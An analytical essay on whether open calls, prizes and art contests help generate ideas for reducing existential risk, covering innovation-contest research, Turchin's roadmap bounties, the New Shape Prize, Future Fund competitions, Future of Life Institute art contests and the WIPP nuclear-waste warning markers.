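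Most problems in existential risk span several fields. For example, a plan to feed people without sunlight involves agriculture, chemical engineering, transport and politics. If the TopCoder result carries over, a large call would help more with such a plan than with a narrow question such as the yield of one crop. But the TopCoder study examined the number of contestants, all of whom were skilled programmers, so it gives no reason to expect the same gain from adding people who know little about any of the fields involved.

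### Whether a language model could replace the outsider

Franke and colleagues suggest that outsiders might have more novel ideas either because they know solutions that already exist in their own market or because they are free of the habits that keep insiders from seeing alternatives. The researchers could not tell which reason mattered more, partly because people often don't know where their ideas come from. Reusing old solutions was common in the InnoCentive survey, where about 72% of winners said they had based their solution at least partly on earlier work, their own or somebody else's. Losers gave similar answers, however, so reuse was not a sign of success.

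The two explanations have different implications now that anyone can consult a language model trained on text from many fields. A specialist can ask the model how roofers or surgeons deal with a similar problem. If outsiders mainly carry known solutions from one field to another, a specialist with a model might get much of the benefit without running an open call. But if outsiders mainly help because they don't share a field's assumptions, a model that learned the subject from that field's own papers might be a poor substitute. It would also lack any knowledge the engineer at the paper mill has that nobody has written down.

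These four studies can't settle the matter, because they compare outsiders with specialists who had no such help. Franke and colleagues note that they did not even compare outsiders with insiders whom somebody had prompted to think in analogies. An organiser today would need that comparison, with a language model supplying the prompts. It would also have to account for entrants' use of models, since many will use one and people who consult the same model may send in similar ideas.

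### Problems with a test and problems without one

A problem is testable if someone can find out whether a proposed solution works before having to rely on it. A firm on InnoCentive could repeat the winning chemistry in its own laboratory. TopCoder had objective scores. Boudreau and colleagues also mention the mining company Goldcorp, which asked the public where to look for gold and could then drill to check the suggestions. The safety-gear study is closer to existential risk in one respect, since its results rest on expert opinion, but a roofer could still test the new belt by making and wearing it.

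Jeppesen and Lakhani treat clear criteria for a solution as a condition for using a contest. They borrow Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, where people know what would count as a solution, and ill-structured ones, where they don't. Well-structured problems can still be hard, and 117 of the 166 on InnoCentive went unsolved.

A test protects outsiders from the prejudices of judges. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within a degree. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, believed that only astronomy could provide a solution. The practical solution was a very accurate clock built by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. A navigator could test the clock at sea, regardless of the board's opinion. Plans to prevent extinction can't be tested this way, so a board choosing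 among them would have to rely on opinions like Newton's.

The lack of a test can also make outsiders look better than they are. A panel can judge whether an idea is novel just by knowing what people have already proposed, but to judge whether it is useful, the panel has to know what would work. The carpentry experts had worn masks for decades, so they could tell that a skater's mask was impractical. No panel has comparable experience of a catastrophe that blocks sunlight for years, so a panel would probably notice the novelty of an outsider's plan and miss some of its practical faults. But a panel that distrusts unfamiliar methods would underrate outsiders instead, and the studies do not show which mistake is more common when nobody can test the ideas.

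Many plans to reduce existential risk have parts that can be tested. The engineer with the paper-mill plan can show how long it takes to convert one mill and how much sugar it produces, but not that governments would pay for idle equipment for forty years or that anyone would distribute the sugar during a famine. An organiser could put the first kind of question to the public with a measurable target, as InnoCentive's firms do, and the evidence from contests applies fairly well to such a call. It applies much less to a call for ways to prevent a permanent worldwide tyranny.

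Splitting a problem up this way can exclude people who would define it differently. A call that asks only how to convert a paper mill faster, for example, is unlikely to attract ideas from someone who thinks mills are the wrong place to start. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that outsiders may succeed partly because they see a problem differently from the firm that posted it, and that firms might do well to involve them in defining problems too.

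## Open calls for ideas, plans and arguments on existential risk

Unlike firms on InnoCentive, people who ask the public how to prevent extinction can't test a solution before paying for it, so they can only pay for the ideas they like. Four such calls have fairly detailed records.

*Roadmap* (Turchin, 2015) made the smallest call, offering $50 of Turchin's own money for each way of preventing extinction missing from its list. The Global Challenges Foundation, set up by the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy, ran the New Shape Prize in 2017 and 2018. The prize sought better ways to govern the world in the face of global catastrophic risks, a wider class than existential ones. The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the other two calls in early 2022, one for project ideas and one for applications for money to run a project.

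| Call | What people could send | Money on offer | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's roadmap | Prevention methods not yet on his list | $50 each, for up to ten | One thread of comments | About 13 offered |
| New Shape Prize | Models of global governance | $5 million in total | 2,700 | 3 of $600,000 |
| Future Fund ideas competition | Projects for the fund's public list | $5,000 each | Nearly 1,000 | 7 of $5,000 and 15 of $1,000 |
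| Future Fund open call | Applications for grants | No fixed sum | Over 1,700 | 69 grants |

### Fifty dollars for each missing idea

Turchin, who writes about extinction risks and life extension, had drawn a chart of every prevention method he knew to counter availability bias, the habit of considering only the ideas that come easily to mind. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, and invited additions in the comments. Turchin alone judged the ideas, which had to be new to the chart, rational and consistent with modern science. Only the first person to post an idea could get the money for it.

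Turchin had budgeted for ten awards and offered about thirteen, worth $650, though one commenter returned an award. He wrote that he had spent twice his budget, which would be $1,000. The only payment he confirmed in the thread was $150 for three awards, which he sent to the Against Malaria Foundation at a winner's request. He arranged the others by private message, so it is unclear whether he paid them.

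Some of the awards were for minor contributions. One commenter earned $50 for suggesting the word "resilient" in place of "robust". A single exchange led to five offers, for ideas that included teaching children about existential risk from the age of five and slowing dangerous research with paperwork. Another commenter, who admitted to posting twice before reading the chart properly, looked up global catastrophic risk on Wikipedia, thought of solutions and then checked them against the chart. The first several were not there. An idea counted as new if Turchin had not written it down, which was an easy standard to meet. But he had set out to list everything, and a newcomer found gaps almost at once, which is modest evidence that asking others for ideas is useful.

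Turchin also did a lot of work on the entries. One commenter proposed that a global army should execute anyone responsible for a catastrophe, along with their families. Turchin replied that the catastrophe would kill them anyway. A judge scoring the entry as written would surely have rejected it, but Turchin took from it the idea of an international law that would punish people for raising existential risks and reward them for lowering them, and he offered a prize for that idea.

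The best example of knowledge from another field came from a commenter who had taken a course in plant disease. The commenter worried that, as food processing becomes more standardised, a resistant pathogen could spread quickly through the world's food supply. Turchin answered that a food shortage could not kill everyone but could contribute to wars, and he described the kind of proposal he could use. The commenter then suggested better quarantine law, portable equipment for finding contaminants in stored food, and new ways to sterilise it without chemicals. A submission form would have collected only the worry, because the suggestions came in response to Turchin's reply.

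Commenters on the public thread also criticized proposals for free. When somebody proposed prediction markets for catastrophes, others argued at length about who would take the losing side of such bets. One commenter withdrew an objection after another pointed out that it rested on confusing markets with polls. Turchin rejected the markets but offered a prize for the idea behind them, that people should prepare first for the most probable catastrophe.

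He openly acknowledged a conflict of interest, since as the chart's author he wanted to include everything, but as the person paying he had a reason to refuse. This matters little at $50 an idea, but any organiser who pays for each accepted idea has the same incentive to reject submissions, and using a separate judge would remove it.

Turchin later wrote in *A Map: Typology of Human Extinction Risks* that the prizes had really helped him improve the roadmap. He offered no prizes for this second map, which listed dangers instead of remedies, because money might make people too creative in thinking up new dangers.

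Offering a prize for each addition to a list of ideas makes the list longer but doesn't help anyone choose from it. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) complained that people had many ideas for prevention but no structure for them. He sorted the methods into plans to prevent a catastrophe, plans to survive one, and plans to leave records for whoever comes next, with a separate category for bad plans, such as deliberately causing small catastrophes to stop progress. He proposed comparing methods by their probability of success, their chance of being ready in time, their opportunity cost and the risk they create.

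### A large prize for governing the world

The New Shape Prize required far more work per entry and offered far more money. According to Democracy Without Borders, a group that supports global democracy, about 60 of the 2,700 entries (2.2%) reached the semi-final and 14 (0.5%) reached the final. Over 200 people discussed the finalists in small groups at a two-day conference in Stockholm, where the foundation announced the three winners a jury had chosen.

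One winning proposal was for a new United Nations Charter, with a General Assembly elected by popular vote, a second chamber for civil society and a standing UN army. Another would have given businesses, charities and young people seats on the UN's existing decision-making bodies. The third would have used AI and other technologies to let ordinary people deliberate about global decisions.

One entry in 900 won, but that rate is a poor measure of the entries' quality because the organiser decided how many prizes to give. The foundation first announced a total of $5 million but awarded $1.8 million. Perhaps the jury found fewer entries worth rewarding than the foundation had hoped, or the foundation kept some of the money to develop the ideas further, as it had said it would.

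The top entries also resembled one another. The director of Democracy Without Borders reached the semi-final with a plan for a world legislature that included a directly elected parliament, much like the new General Assembly in the first winning proposal. His organisation was also reporting on the contest, so his entry gave it an interest in the contest. Another semi-finalist proposed a way to reform the UN Charter. People who had worked on UN reform for years apparently used the contest to submit ideas they already held, which was sensible but meant they weren't looking for unfamiliar ones.

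Nobody can try out a new UN Charter before adopting it. Amending the current one requires ratification by two thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A jury can form some view of how an elected assembly would work, but it has much less evidence for judging whether five rival powers would ever agree to one. Eight years later, the UN has neither an elected assembly nor a standing army. Changes of this size could take decades, so this isn't a fair test of the proposals, but it shows how long an organiser might have to wait to learn anything. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists the winning and shortlisted entries for anyone who wants to take them up.

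### A thousand ideas in a week

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with a public list of projects it hoped somebody would start. It then offered $5,000, or more in exceptional cases, for any new idea it liked enough to add. It set no limit on the number of winners, so its yield is more informative than the New Shape Prize's. The Future Fund (2022) gave people one week and asked them to use the format of its own list, which gave each project a title, a category and about a paragraph of text. Its example was a centre that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and scan them for any dangerous pathogen, known or unknown. Entrants could post their ideas as comments on the Effective Altruism Forum or submit them privately.

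Nearly 1,000 entries arrived, about twice as many as the fund expected. The announcement drew more than double the comments of any other post on the forum. When the Future Fund published the results, it named six winning ideas:

- support for independent researchers, such as an affiliation for submitting journal articles and help with managing grants
- a service to translate texts about effective altruism
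- alternative rules for drug regulators, whose usual caution could block treatments during a catastrophe
- an organisation to supply training data for research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend
- a company to collect carefully checked human judgements for the same research
- detailed, realistic stories about how the present could develop into a future with much more advanced technology

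The fund said it would probably list only one of the two data ideas, or a mixture of both. It gave another $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse for a list of projects that suited the effective altruism movement better than the fund's website. Fifteen honourable mentions got $1,000 each, for ideas ranging from a global campaign against lead paint to a scheme for rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. In total, the fund paid out $50,000, or about $50 per entry, and 0.6% of entries won a place on the fund's list.

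The number of winners was within the fund's forecast of five to ten, but the organisers were surprised to see no idea exceptional enough to deserve more than $5,000. They already knew most of the ideas they liked, and entries were mainly useful for reminding them of forgotten projects or explaining those projects clearly.

This result is disappointing for anyone who expects a crowd to find what specialists have missed, but it has several possible explanations. The entrants and judges largely belonged to one movement and read the same things, so they probably had many of the same ideas. A limit of a week and a paragraph also leaves little room for original work. Anyone willing to run an excellent project of their own had a better option, because the fund was also taking applications for grants worth far more than $5,000. The judges may also have favoured ideas they recognised. They reported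 that most of the ideas *they liked* were familiar, but judges who underrate strange ideas would report the same thing.

The awards show the value of a clear explanation. Two went to proposals to translate effective altruist texts. The full winner, which received $5,000, explained why non-native readers find academic English slow to read and how translation might make the movement more varied. Kat Woods's entry, which was only two sentences long, received an honourable mention.

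A commenter on the results also doubted that translation would work. He thought a country needs a highly competent group of people who can work out what effective altruism means there, and that translated books don't create one. He cited a Japanese edition of one of the movement's best-known books, which he said had sold reasonably well without leading to much activity in Japan. The idea may still be good in some form, but the judges could not tell from a paragraph which form the entrant had in mind.

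The fund advised future entrants to be concrete. It found a specific approach to a problem much more helpful than a suggestion that somebody should research it. It also wanted entrants to explain why ordinary markets would not already provide the service, and it hoped for fewer projects that merely promoted the movement. Two of its six winners, the translation service and the support for independent researchers, would have mainly served the movement's readers and members.

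A small team can also produce a list of ideas without an open call. Three researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the same movement, made one in about 100 hours. Reading 1,000 entries at six minutes each also takes 100 hours, not counting the time judges spend discussing entries or writing to the winners. If each of the Future Fund's entrants spent an hour, that added another 1,000 hours. To justify the extra time, an open call has to find ideas that are better than the small team's or different from them, and the Future Fund's organisers did not think theirs had found many.

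### What the forum's readers preferred

Readers could vote on the public entries, so their judgement can be roughly compared with the funder's. One reader made this comparison in a comment on the Future Fund's announcement. Three of the six winning ideas were public, and none of those three was among the 75 entries with the most votes. They averaged 20 points, while the 21 most popular entries averaged 52. At least 86 entries that won nothing had more points than the lowest-scoring award winner.

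The match between votes and awards, which the reader called low, was low for the winners but fairly good for the honourable mentions. Nine of the fifteen honourable mentions were public, and eight of those were in the top 75, including four in the top 11. Even if there had been only 150 public entries, we would expect only four or five of the nine to be in the top 75 by chance. But the judges could see the votes, and the agreement means less if popular demand influenced the honourable mentions, as the reader suspected.

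The votes were also a poor measure of what readers thought. People saw the most popular entries first and probably didn't scroll through hundreds of others, so an early lead tended to last. At one point the oldest entry, a proposal to evaluate past grants that later got an honourable mention, had the most votes. One of the three public winners appeared on the forum only two weeks after the deadline. That leaves two winners for a fair comparison, far too few to show whether the crowd or the fund had better judgement. Readers suggested hiding the scores and shuffling the entries, or asking people which of two entries was better, and either would have made the votes more useful.

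Half of the winners and 40% of the honourable mentions were submitted privately. The reader thought private entries might have been better on average. That would follow if they made up much less than 40% of all entries, but the fund did not publish their share.

Making entries public also let people build on them. One person proposed small offices for effective altruists in cities such as Boston. A reply expanded this to standard offices in up to 100 towns and cities, and a further reply proposed founding a city. The first reply received $1,000. Under Turchin's rule, which paid the first person to post an idea, the money might have gone to the original proposal. Commenters also checked whether ideas were new, at no cost to the fund. When somebody proposed an inquiry into the failures of the response to COVID-19, others pointed to an existing international report and a research project already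 under way.

### What the organisers' hours bought

The Future Fund's other call, for grant applications, ran for three weeks from 28 February 2022. That June, the Future Fund (2022) reported that it had funded 69 of over 1,700 applications, or 4%, at a cost of about $27 million.

The first reviewers scored each application out of ten. They gave a fifth of the applications at least 6, and the fund eventually paid for 18% of those. These grants, about 61 in all, made up nearly nine in ten of the projects it funded. A quick first reading therefore predicted the final decisions well, but this doesn't show that the reading was accurate. The same organisation made both judgements, and a reviewer who dismissed a good application at the start may have ended its chances.

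Most applications had little to do with the fund's goals. The staff could quickly reject these and approve the most obvious successes. They spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and the whole process took about twice as long as they had hoped. The debates were probably a poor use of time. If two applications really are close in quality, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and if they only look close because the judges know too little, more debate among the same judges may not help. The fund said that next time it would consider spending less time on borderline applications and relying more on outside reviewers.

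The fund estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. Its favorite was regranting, in which it gave over 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants. By mid-June, regranting had led to 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The fund's staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call.

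A commenter asked whether the estimate of value per hour included the regrantors' own hours. If not, part of the apparent saving was work that had moved from staff to regrantors. For example, if 100 regrantors each spent 20 hours looking for projects, that would add 2,000 hours to the total. The commenter also noted that an open call takes more of the applicants' time, which makes a fair comparison harder, though an applicant's hour may not be worth the same as a grantmaker's.

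The "value" in the estimate was also the fund's own opinion, formed within four months of the first grants, before most projects had produced anything. The fund thought the open call had given a reasonable return on its time and money. It was less positive about the ideas competition, which it grouped with its public forms for recommending grants and prizes. All of these had given it less useful information than it had hoped, and it closed the forms.

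The ideas had little time to produce results before FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned, leaving the list without its intended funder. Before then, the fund identified a few grants that its project list had helped to shape, including one to Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academic experts. Publishing a list can therefore lead to projects, though the fund did not credit any of these grants to an idea from the competition.

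### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A call for arguments is in one respect easier to judge than a call for projects, because a funder can tell whether an essay has changed its opinion. Later in 2022 the Future Fund tried to make this exact by publishing its probabilities. It put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, at 20% by 2043. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35%, or the 20% down to 10% or up to 45%.

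Raising a probability from 15% to 35% triples the odds, from about 0.18 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an entrant arguing for that increase needed evidence about three times as likely to exist if catastrophe was coming as if it was not. Lowering the probability to 7% required evidence about 2.3 times as likely to exist if catastrophe was not coming as if it was. A decisive experiment could easily provide evidence this strong, but it is a lot to ask of an essay on a subject that the readers have already studied for years.

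However, the design rewards persuasion whether or not the argument is right. A brilliant but mistaken essay could win by moving the fund to 35%, but no essay arguing that 15% was about right could win this prize, however sound it was. The fund's promised jury of superforecasters would not have removed this problem, since a false argument can persuade superforecasters too.

FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held its own contest on much the same questions, with only its own staff as judges. This makes sense if the purpose is to change the minds of the people who allocate the money, because they can say whether an essay has done so, and an outside jury's favourite might not persuade them. But entrants then have to trust the funder to recognise that it was wrong. A funder could reduce both problems by letting its staff pick the winners and publishing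 an outside jury's ranking alongside them.

Organisations have also asked for plans and policies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, offered bounties for ideas for its Launch Sequence, a collection of proposed AI projects. In 2026 OpenAI asked for policy ideas. OpenAI would be subject to such policies and so has an interest in which ones it promotes. Its selection would therefore not be a neutral guide to the best ideas, even if it received a very large number of them.

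### Whether the winners were outsiders

Few of the people who won these contests look like outsiders. Two of the New Shape Prize's three winning entries came from people with long experience of international institutions. Augusto Lopez-Claros, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, wrote one with Arthur Lyon Dahl, a former senior official of the UN Environment Programme, and Maja Groff, an international lawyer. Natalie Samarasinghe, who ran the United Nations Association in the United Kingdom, wrote the other. The third entry came from Soushiant Zanganehpour, an entrepreneur and the closest to an outsider, and it relied more on new technology than the other two did.

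At least two of the Future Fund's six winners, Elizabeth Barnes and Mark Xu, were AI alignment researchers. Barnes's entry depended on knowledge that an engineer in another industry could not have had. She explained that some alignment teams managed their own contractors because the existing data companies did not fully meet their needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 essay contest drew over 600 entries, and its winners were also mostly experts.

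Experts may win because their entries are better, because they write in the style judges expect, or because most entrants are experts. The InnoCentive study could separate some of these explanations because it surveyed losers as well as winners. The Future Fund published its winners' names but not how many entrants came from outside the movement, so the results don't show whether outsiders did badly or few of them entered.

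The second possibility is quite likely for the ideas competition. The fund ran it for one week on the movement's forum, and several categories and winning ideas concerned the movement itself. A power engineer or a food scientist with a useful idea would have had to hear about the competition within days, on a site they had no reason to visit. The competition is therefore very weak evidence of what outsiders can contribute, though it tests reasonably well whether a community has ideas that its main funders have overlooked.

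The open call for grants was a somewhat better test because the Future Fund advertised it widely on Twitter and tried to make applying easy. The fund hoped to reach people such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk but did not yet work on it. It reported that few such people applied. Most of the applications that interested it were from effective altruists or people already working in its areas.

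A commenter objected that the fund should not conclude much from the result, because three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no connection to the movement to develop a fundable idea. Another said they had links to the movement and followed FTX's founder on Twitter but heard of the fund only in mid-April, weeks after the deadline. These objections are fair, since a call that stays open for six months and advertises in engineering journals could get a different response.

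Biosecurity was the one partial exception, where the open call brought in about as many projects that the fund might otherwise have missed as it had expected. They included work on better protective equipment, a study of whether electromagnetic radiation can inactivate viruses, and a project on sterilising pathogens at the University of Ottawa. The fund also gave $1.5 million for alignment research by Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, and his students and collaborators. These applicants fit the pattern from InnoCentive, where the successful outsider was often a specialist in another field. Biosecurity may have attracted more of them because people can test parts of it, and doctors, virologists and engineers already know how to work on those parts.

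An open call also finds only people who decide to apply. One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered him funding to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity over an offer from a law firm. Regranting can find people who would never have seen a call, but it depends on what the regrantors read and whom they know, and most regrantors were people the fund already knew or trusted.

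## Contests for artists and the wider public

The Future Fund's open call attracted few people from outside the field. Contests for artists seem to attract more, judging by winners such as a British filmmaker and a songwriter from Los Angeles. But the organisers seldom ask for a plan. Some ask for a picture of a future that turned out well, and others ask for a work that explains a danger. Very rarely, they ask for a design that must itself prevent harm, such as a warning that people will still understand in thousands of years.

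A warning of that sort is a proposal to reduce risk in the narrow sense, but a film or a story can reduce risk only through its audience. Suppose a million people watch a film, one in a hundred changes their mind, and one in a thousand of those does something about it. That leaves ten people, and the film's effect on the risk depends entirely on what they do.

### Pictures of a good future

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, ran a contest in worldbuilding, the craft of inventing a consistent fictional world. The rules in its *Worldbuilding competition* set the year as 2045 and specified that AGI had existed for at least five years. In each imagined world, the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

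To explain how this came about, each team had to write a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to a list of questions. It also had to make a picture, video or other piece of media. The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. Twenty teams reached the final and eight won, or 5.6% of all teams.

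The organisers wanted to counter the gloom of most films about AI and to gather ideas. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said in the IEEE Spectrum article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) that new institutions in the entries could become real policy efforts. One finalist, Rebecca Rapple, invented a currency that people earn through good deeds and that loses value the longer they keep it. A team from Nairobi imagined "digital nations" that anyone can join from anywhere.

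An economist could examine the currency in Rapple's story as a proposal, but it comes from an AGI that loves everybody and that nearly everybody trusts. Alignment researchers are trying to work out how to build such an AGI, so the story assumes the hardest part. Anyone who wanted a usable plan from one of these worlds would have to separate the mechanism from the story and check whether it still worked.

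The rules also excluded worlds without AGI by 2040, so one winner could not enter the future he thought most likely to go well. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the contest, he said his best guess was that humanity survives *because* AGI arrives much more slowly than in his story. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to come even that fast and for people to handle it well enough.

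Readers also tend to find a timeline more believable as its details accumulate, even though each detail makes the whole less probable. Covering every year from 2022 to 2045 takes at least 48 events. If each had a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all 48 would be about 0.6%. The institute said clearly that worldbuilding is not prediction, but the judges were looking for plausibility.

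Some of the winners were specialists. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported that a team from two research centres won second prize. The team's seven academics had to agree on one future for their world, "Core Central", and the Future of Life Institute thought the resulting messiness made the world more realistic.

The Future of Life Institute followed up mainly with more media. Its podcast series, *Imagine A World*, featured interviews with the creators of all eight winning worlds, and the institute stressed that it was not endorsing any one idea. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced a partnership on a scriptwriting contest for the pilot of a television series set in a hopeful future. Both projects might help people think about what they want, which is useful because a plan needs a goal, but neither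 turns the fictional institutions into policies.

Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, ran a similar contest for beginners in 2026 through its Existential Hope programme. The AI Futures Challenge offered $5,000 for the best world and five prizes of $1,000. Existential Hope's *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026) argues that people will not reach a good future by accident without a vivid idea of one.

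Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, but they first had to complete Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* (2026), a free 90-minute course with assignments that guided them through building their world. Requiring a course is a sensible answer to the complaint that outsiders don't know enough to contribute. However, it probably makes entrants' ideas more alike, because they all start from the same lectures and worksheets.

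The online gallery of worlds from the course has ten pages with up to eight worlds each, so it holds at most 80. At least one is not an entry, since its author labelled it a test of the submission form.

### Works that explain a danger

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute turned from hope to warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) asked for works in any medium that would explain superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms even the best human experts across a very wide range of mental tasks, and how it might threaten humanity. Over 180 entries arrived. Nine judges voted on three criteria:

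- how well the work conveyed the risks to its intended audience, which mattered most
- whether it was scientifically accurate and plausible
- how easily a large number of people could see and enjoy it

The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but the judges liked Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* so much that the institute added a grand prize of $20,000 for it. In the film, television writers have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would act. This lets the characters raise a viewer's objections and argue about them.

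The other prizes went to two explanatory videos, a set of magazine covers from the future, a graphic novel and a multimedia story. In all, six of just over 180 entries won prizes, or about 3%. Seven more received honourable mentions without money. Several judges complained about length, and one said that a film had lost marks for accessibility because it ran over 34 minutes.

The 2025 contest *Keep the Future Human* had a narrower subject. Entrants had to engage with the essay of that name, in which Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argues that humanity should not build AGI and superintelligence. They could also submit a distribution plan describing the intended audience and how the work would reach it. Judges considered the plan's strength, and Keep The Future Human offered grants of $500 or more to carry out the best ones. The plans address a weakness of art contests,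 which is that good work may reach few people.

The contest received more than 300 entries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), 24 of them won prizes worth over $100,000 in total. The five grand prizes went to a cooperative board game, two interactive games about decisions on AI, an animated film, and a short story about a researcher who is terrified that her laboratory will win the race to AGI. The organisers had also suggested writing a detailed plank for a political party's platform, but none of the grand prizes went to a policy proposal of this kind.

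Songs are even less like proposals. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and HiiiWAV, a technology incubator in Oakland, announced a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. The judges included a rapper, a producer and experts from the center, and the finalists' songs were performed live in Oakland on 3 October. The first prize of $15,000 went to "The Bluebirds", a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. Only the third-place song was mainly about building something that people can no longer control. The songs fit the contest's subject, which was life with AI in general, but most of the prize money therefore went to works about other harms.

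### Whether the works changed anyone

HiiiWAV's co-founder said that a room full of people who had never read a report on AI safety "understood exactly what's at stake" after hearing the songs. They may have, but applause is weak evidence of understanding, and none of the winner announcements, for the songs or for the Future of Life Institute's contests, includes a measurement of what audiences learned or did.

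The evidence that contests cause people to make things is slightly better. The maker of one winning video in *Superintelligence Imagined* interviewed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. But the anonymous maker of an 80-minute film had done part of the work before the contest began, so counting every entry as a result of the contest would overstate its effect.

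An organiser could easily measure the effect on viewers by showing *Writing Doom* to a random half of 1,000 volunteers and, a week later, asking all of them to explain the argument for the risk and the best objection to it. The contest brief encouraged artists to test prototypes on their audience, but the judges voted on their own impressions. Online shares are easier to count, but they only measure reach. The judges of Existential Hope's 2026 meme prize have to guess even at that, because they assess whether an entry is the kind of thing people would share.

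### Persuasion and truth

A contest for emotionally moving works can reward entries that are persuasive but wrong, as could the Future Fund's prizes for arguments that changed its mind. The fund's staff at least knew the subject, whereas a film for the general public reaches people who can't easily check its claims.

The brief for *Superintelligence Imagined* stated that humanity "should expect to lose control by default" if it builds agents more capable than people in every way, which sceptics dispute. A film arguing that such agents would be easy to control would have failed the most important criterion, however good it was. *Keep the Future Human* went further, because judges scored each entry partly on how well it spread the ideas of one essay, whose author was one of the judges.

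The organisers respond that accuracy counts too. In its brief for *Superintelligence Imagined*, the Future of Life Institute urged entrants to study the existing research, and its reading list included three works with opposing arguments, among them Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The judges sometimes objected to errors. One complained that in a video game about running an AI company, nearly all technological progress seemed to make society worse off. The game received an honourable mention but no prize money.

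This answer is only partly convincing. The brief suggested that artists might address the counterarguments because their audience could be sceptical, which treats the counterarguments as obstacles to persuasion. It justified accuracy similarly, saying that an unrealistic work is unlikely to make people take the issue seriously. That reason applies only to errors the audience would notice. One judge also excused the graphic novel's sensationalism, saying readers expect it in a comic book.

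The organisers could reply that health agencies judge campaign posters in the same way, and that nobody asks an anti-smoking poster to present the case for smoking. But researchers had established that smoking was harmful before anyone designed the posters, whereas experts still disagree about how likely a superintelligent AI is to escape control. The stronger one thinks the case for that risk is, the better the comparison holds. Regardless, an organiser could have people on both sides of the dispute check the factual claims in each finalist's entry before the judges vote on the entry's appeal.

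A realistic story about a weapon can contain an information hazard, so more accuracy is not always better. In a comment on a prize-winning story, Jord Nguyen, a winner of Youth4Disarmament's *Sci-Fi Futures Youth Challenge*, mentions research in which a drug-discovery algorithm generated toxic chemicals instead. That research is already public, but a contest that rewards realism gives artists a reason to look for details that are not yet public, and a successful work would expose far more people to them than a confidential plan would.

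### A warning that must last 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, near Carlsbad in New Mexico, stores clothing, tools and other debris contaminated with plutonium about 650 metres underground. Its warning signs have to stop people from digging there by accident during the next 10,000 years. The waste is not an existential risk. According to *Risk Considerations for WIPP Passive Institutional Controls* (2015), the site's design should keep it from posing a significant risk to future populations, and accidental digging was the only credible way a consequential release could happen. But as with plans to prevent extinction, nobody alive today can find out whether the signs work.

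The United States invited experts. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes four teams of four people who worked out what societies might live near the site. The teams relied on judgement because no experiment, observation or model could settle the question. One team, which included the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, estimated how people might break in by accident (Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*).

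According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Expert Judgement on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, two further teams were asked to design a marking system and estimate how well it would deter various kinds of intrusion. One team included an anthropologist, an astronomer and an archaeologist, and the other included Jon Lomberg, an independent artist. Sandia chose everyone on the panel.

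Sandia National Laboratories' *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* lists in its abstract seven principles that the experts agreed on. For example, the site should use several means of communication, such as words, pictographs and scientific diagrams, and materials that nobody would want to steal and reuse. Messages must also be truthful and informative. Truthfulness helps the design work, since a monument that threatens a curse may frighten people away for a while, but once somebody digs a metre down and survives, people have no reason to believe its other warnings.

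*Appel à projets artistiques* (2016), from France's radioactive waste agency, Andra, asked artists for works that would keep the memory of disposal sites alive for future generations. It was open to all artists except three earlier winners, a simple way to bring in new people. The rules also said that the projects were exploratory and not necessarily meant to be built. Unlike Sandia's teams, the artists did not have to estimate how well their works would deter people.

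Neither approach has yet led to a tested warning being installed. The American panel produced principles and preliminary designs, but the design magazine Nightingale explains that the markers are not yet in use because there is currently no need to deter people from the area. The US Department of Energy claimed that markers and records would cut the likelihood of intrusion by 99% for the first 700 years after the site closes. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency refused to give the department credit for this reduction because it had not derived the figure from a formal process of expert judgement.

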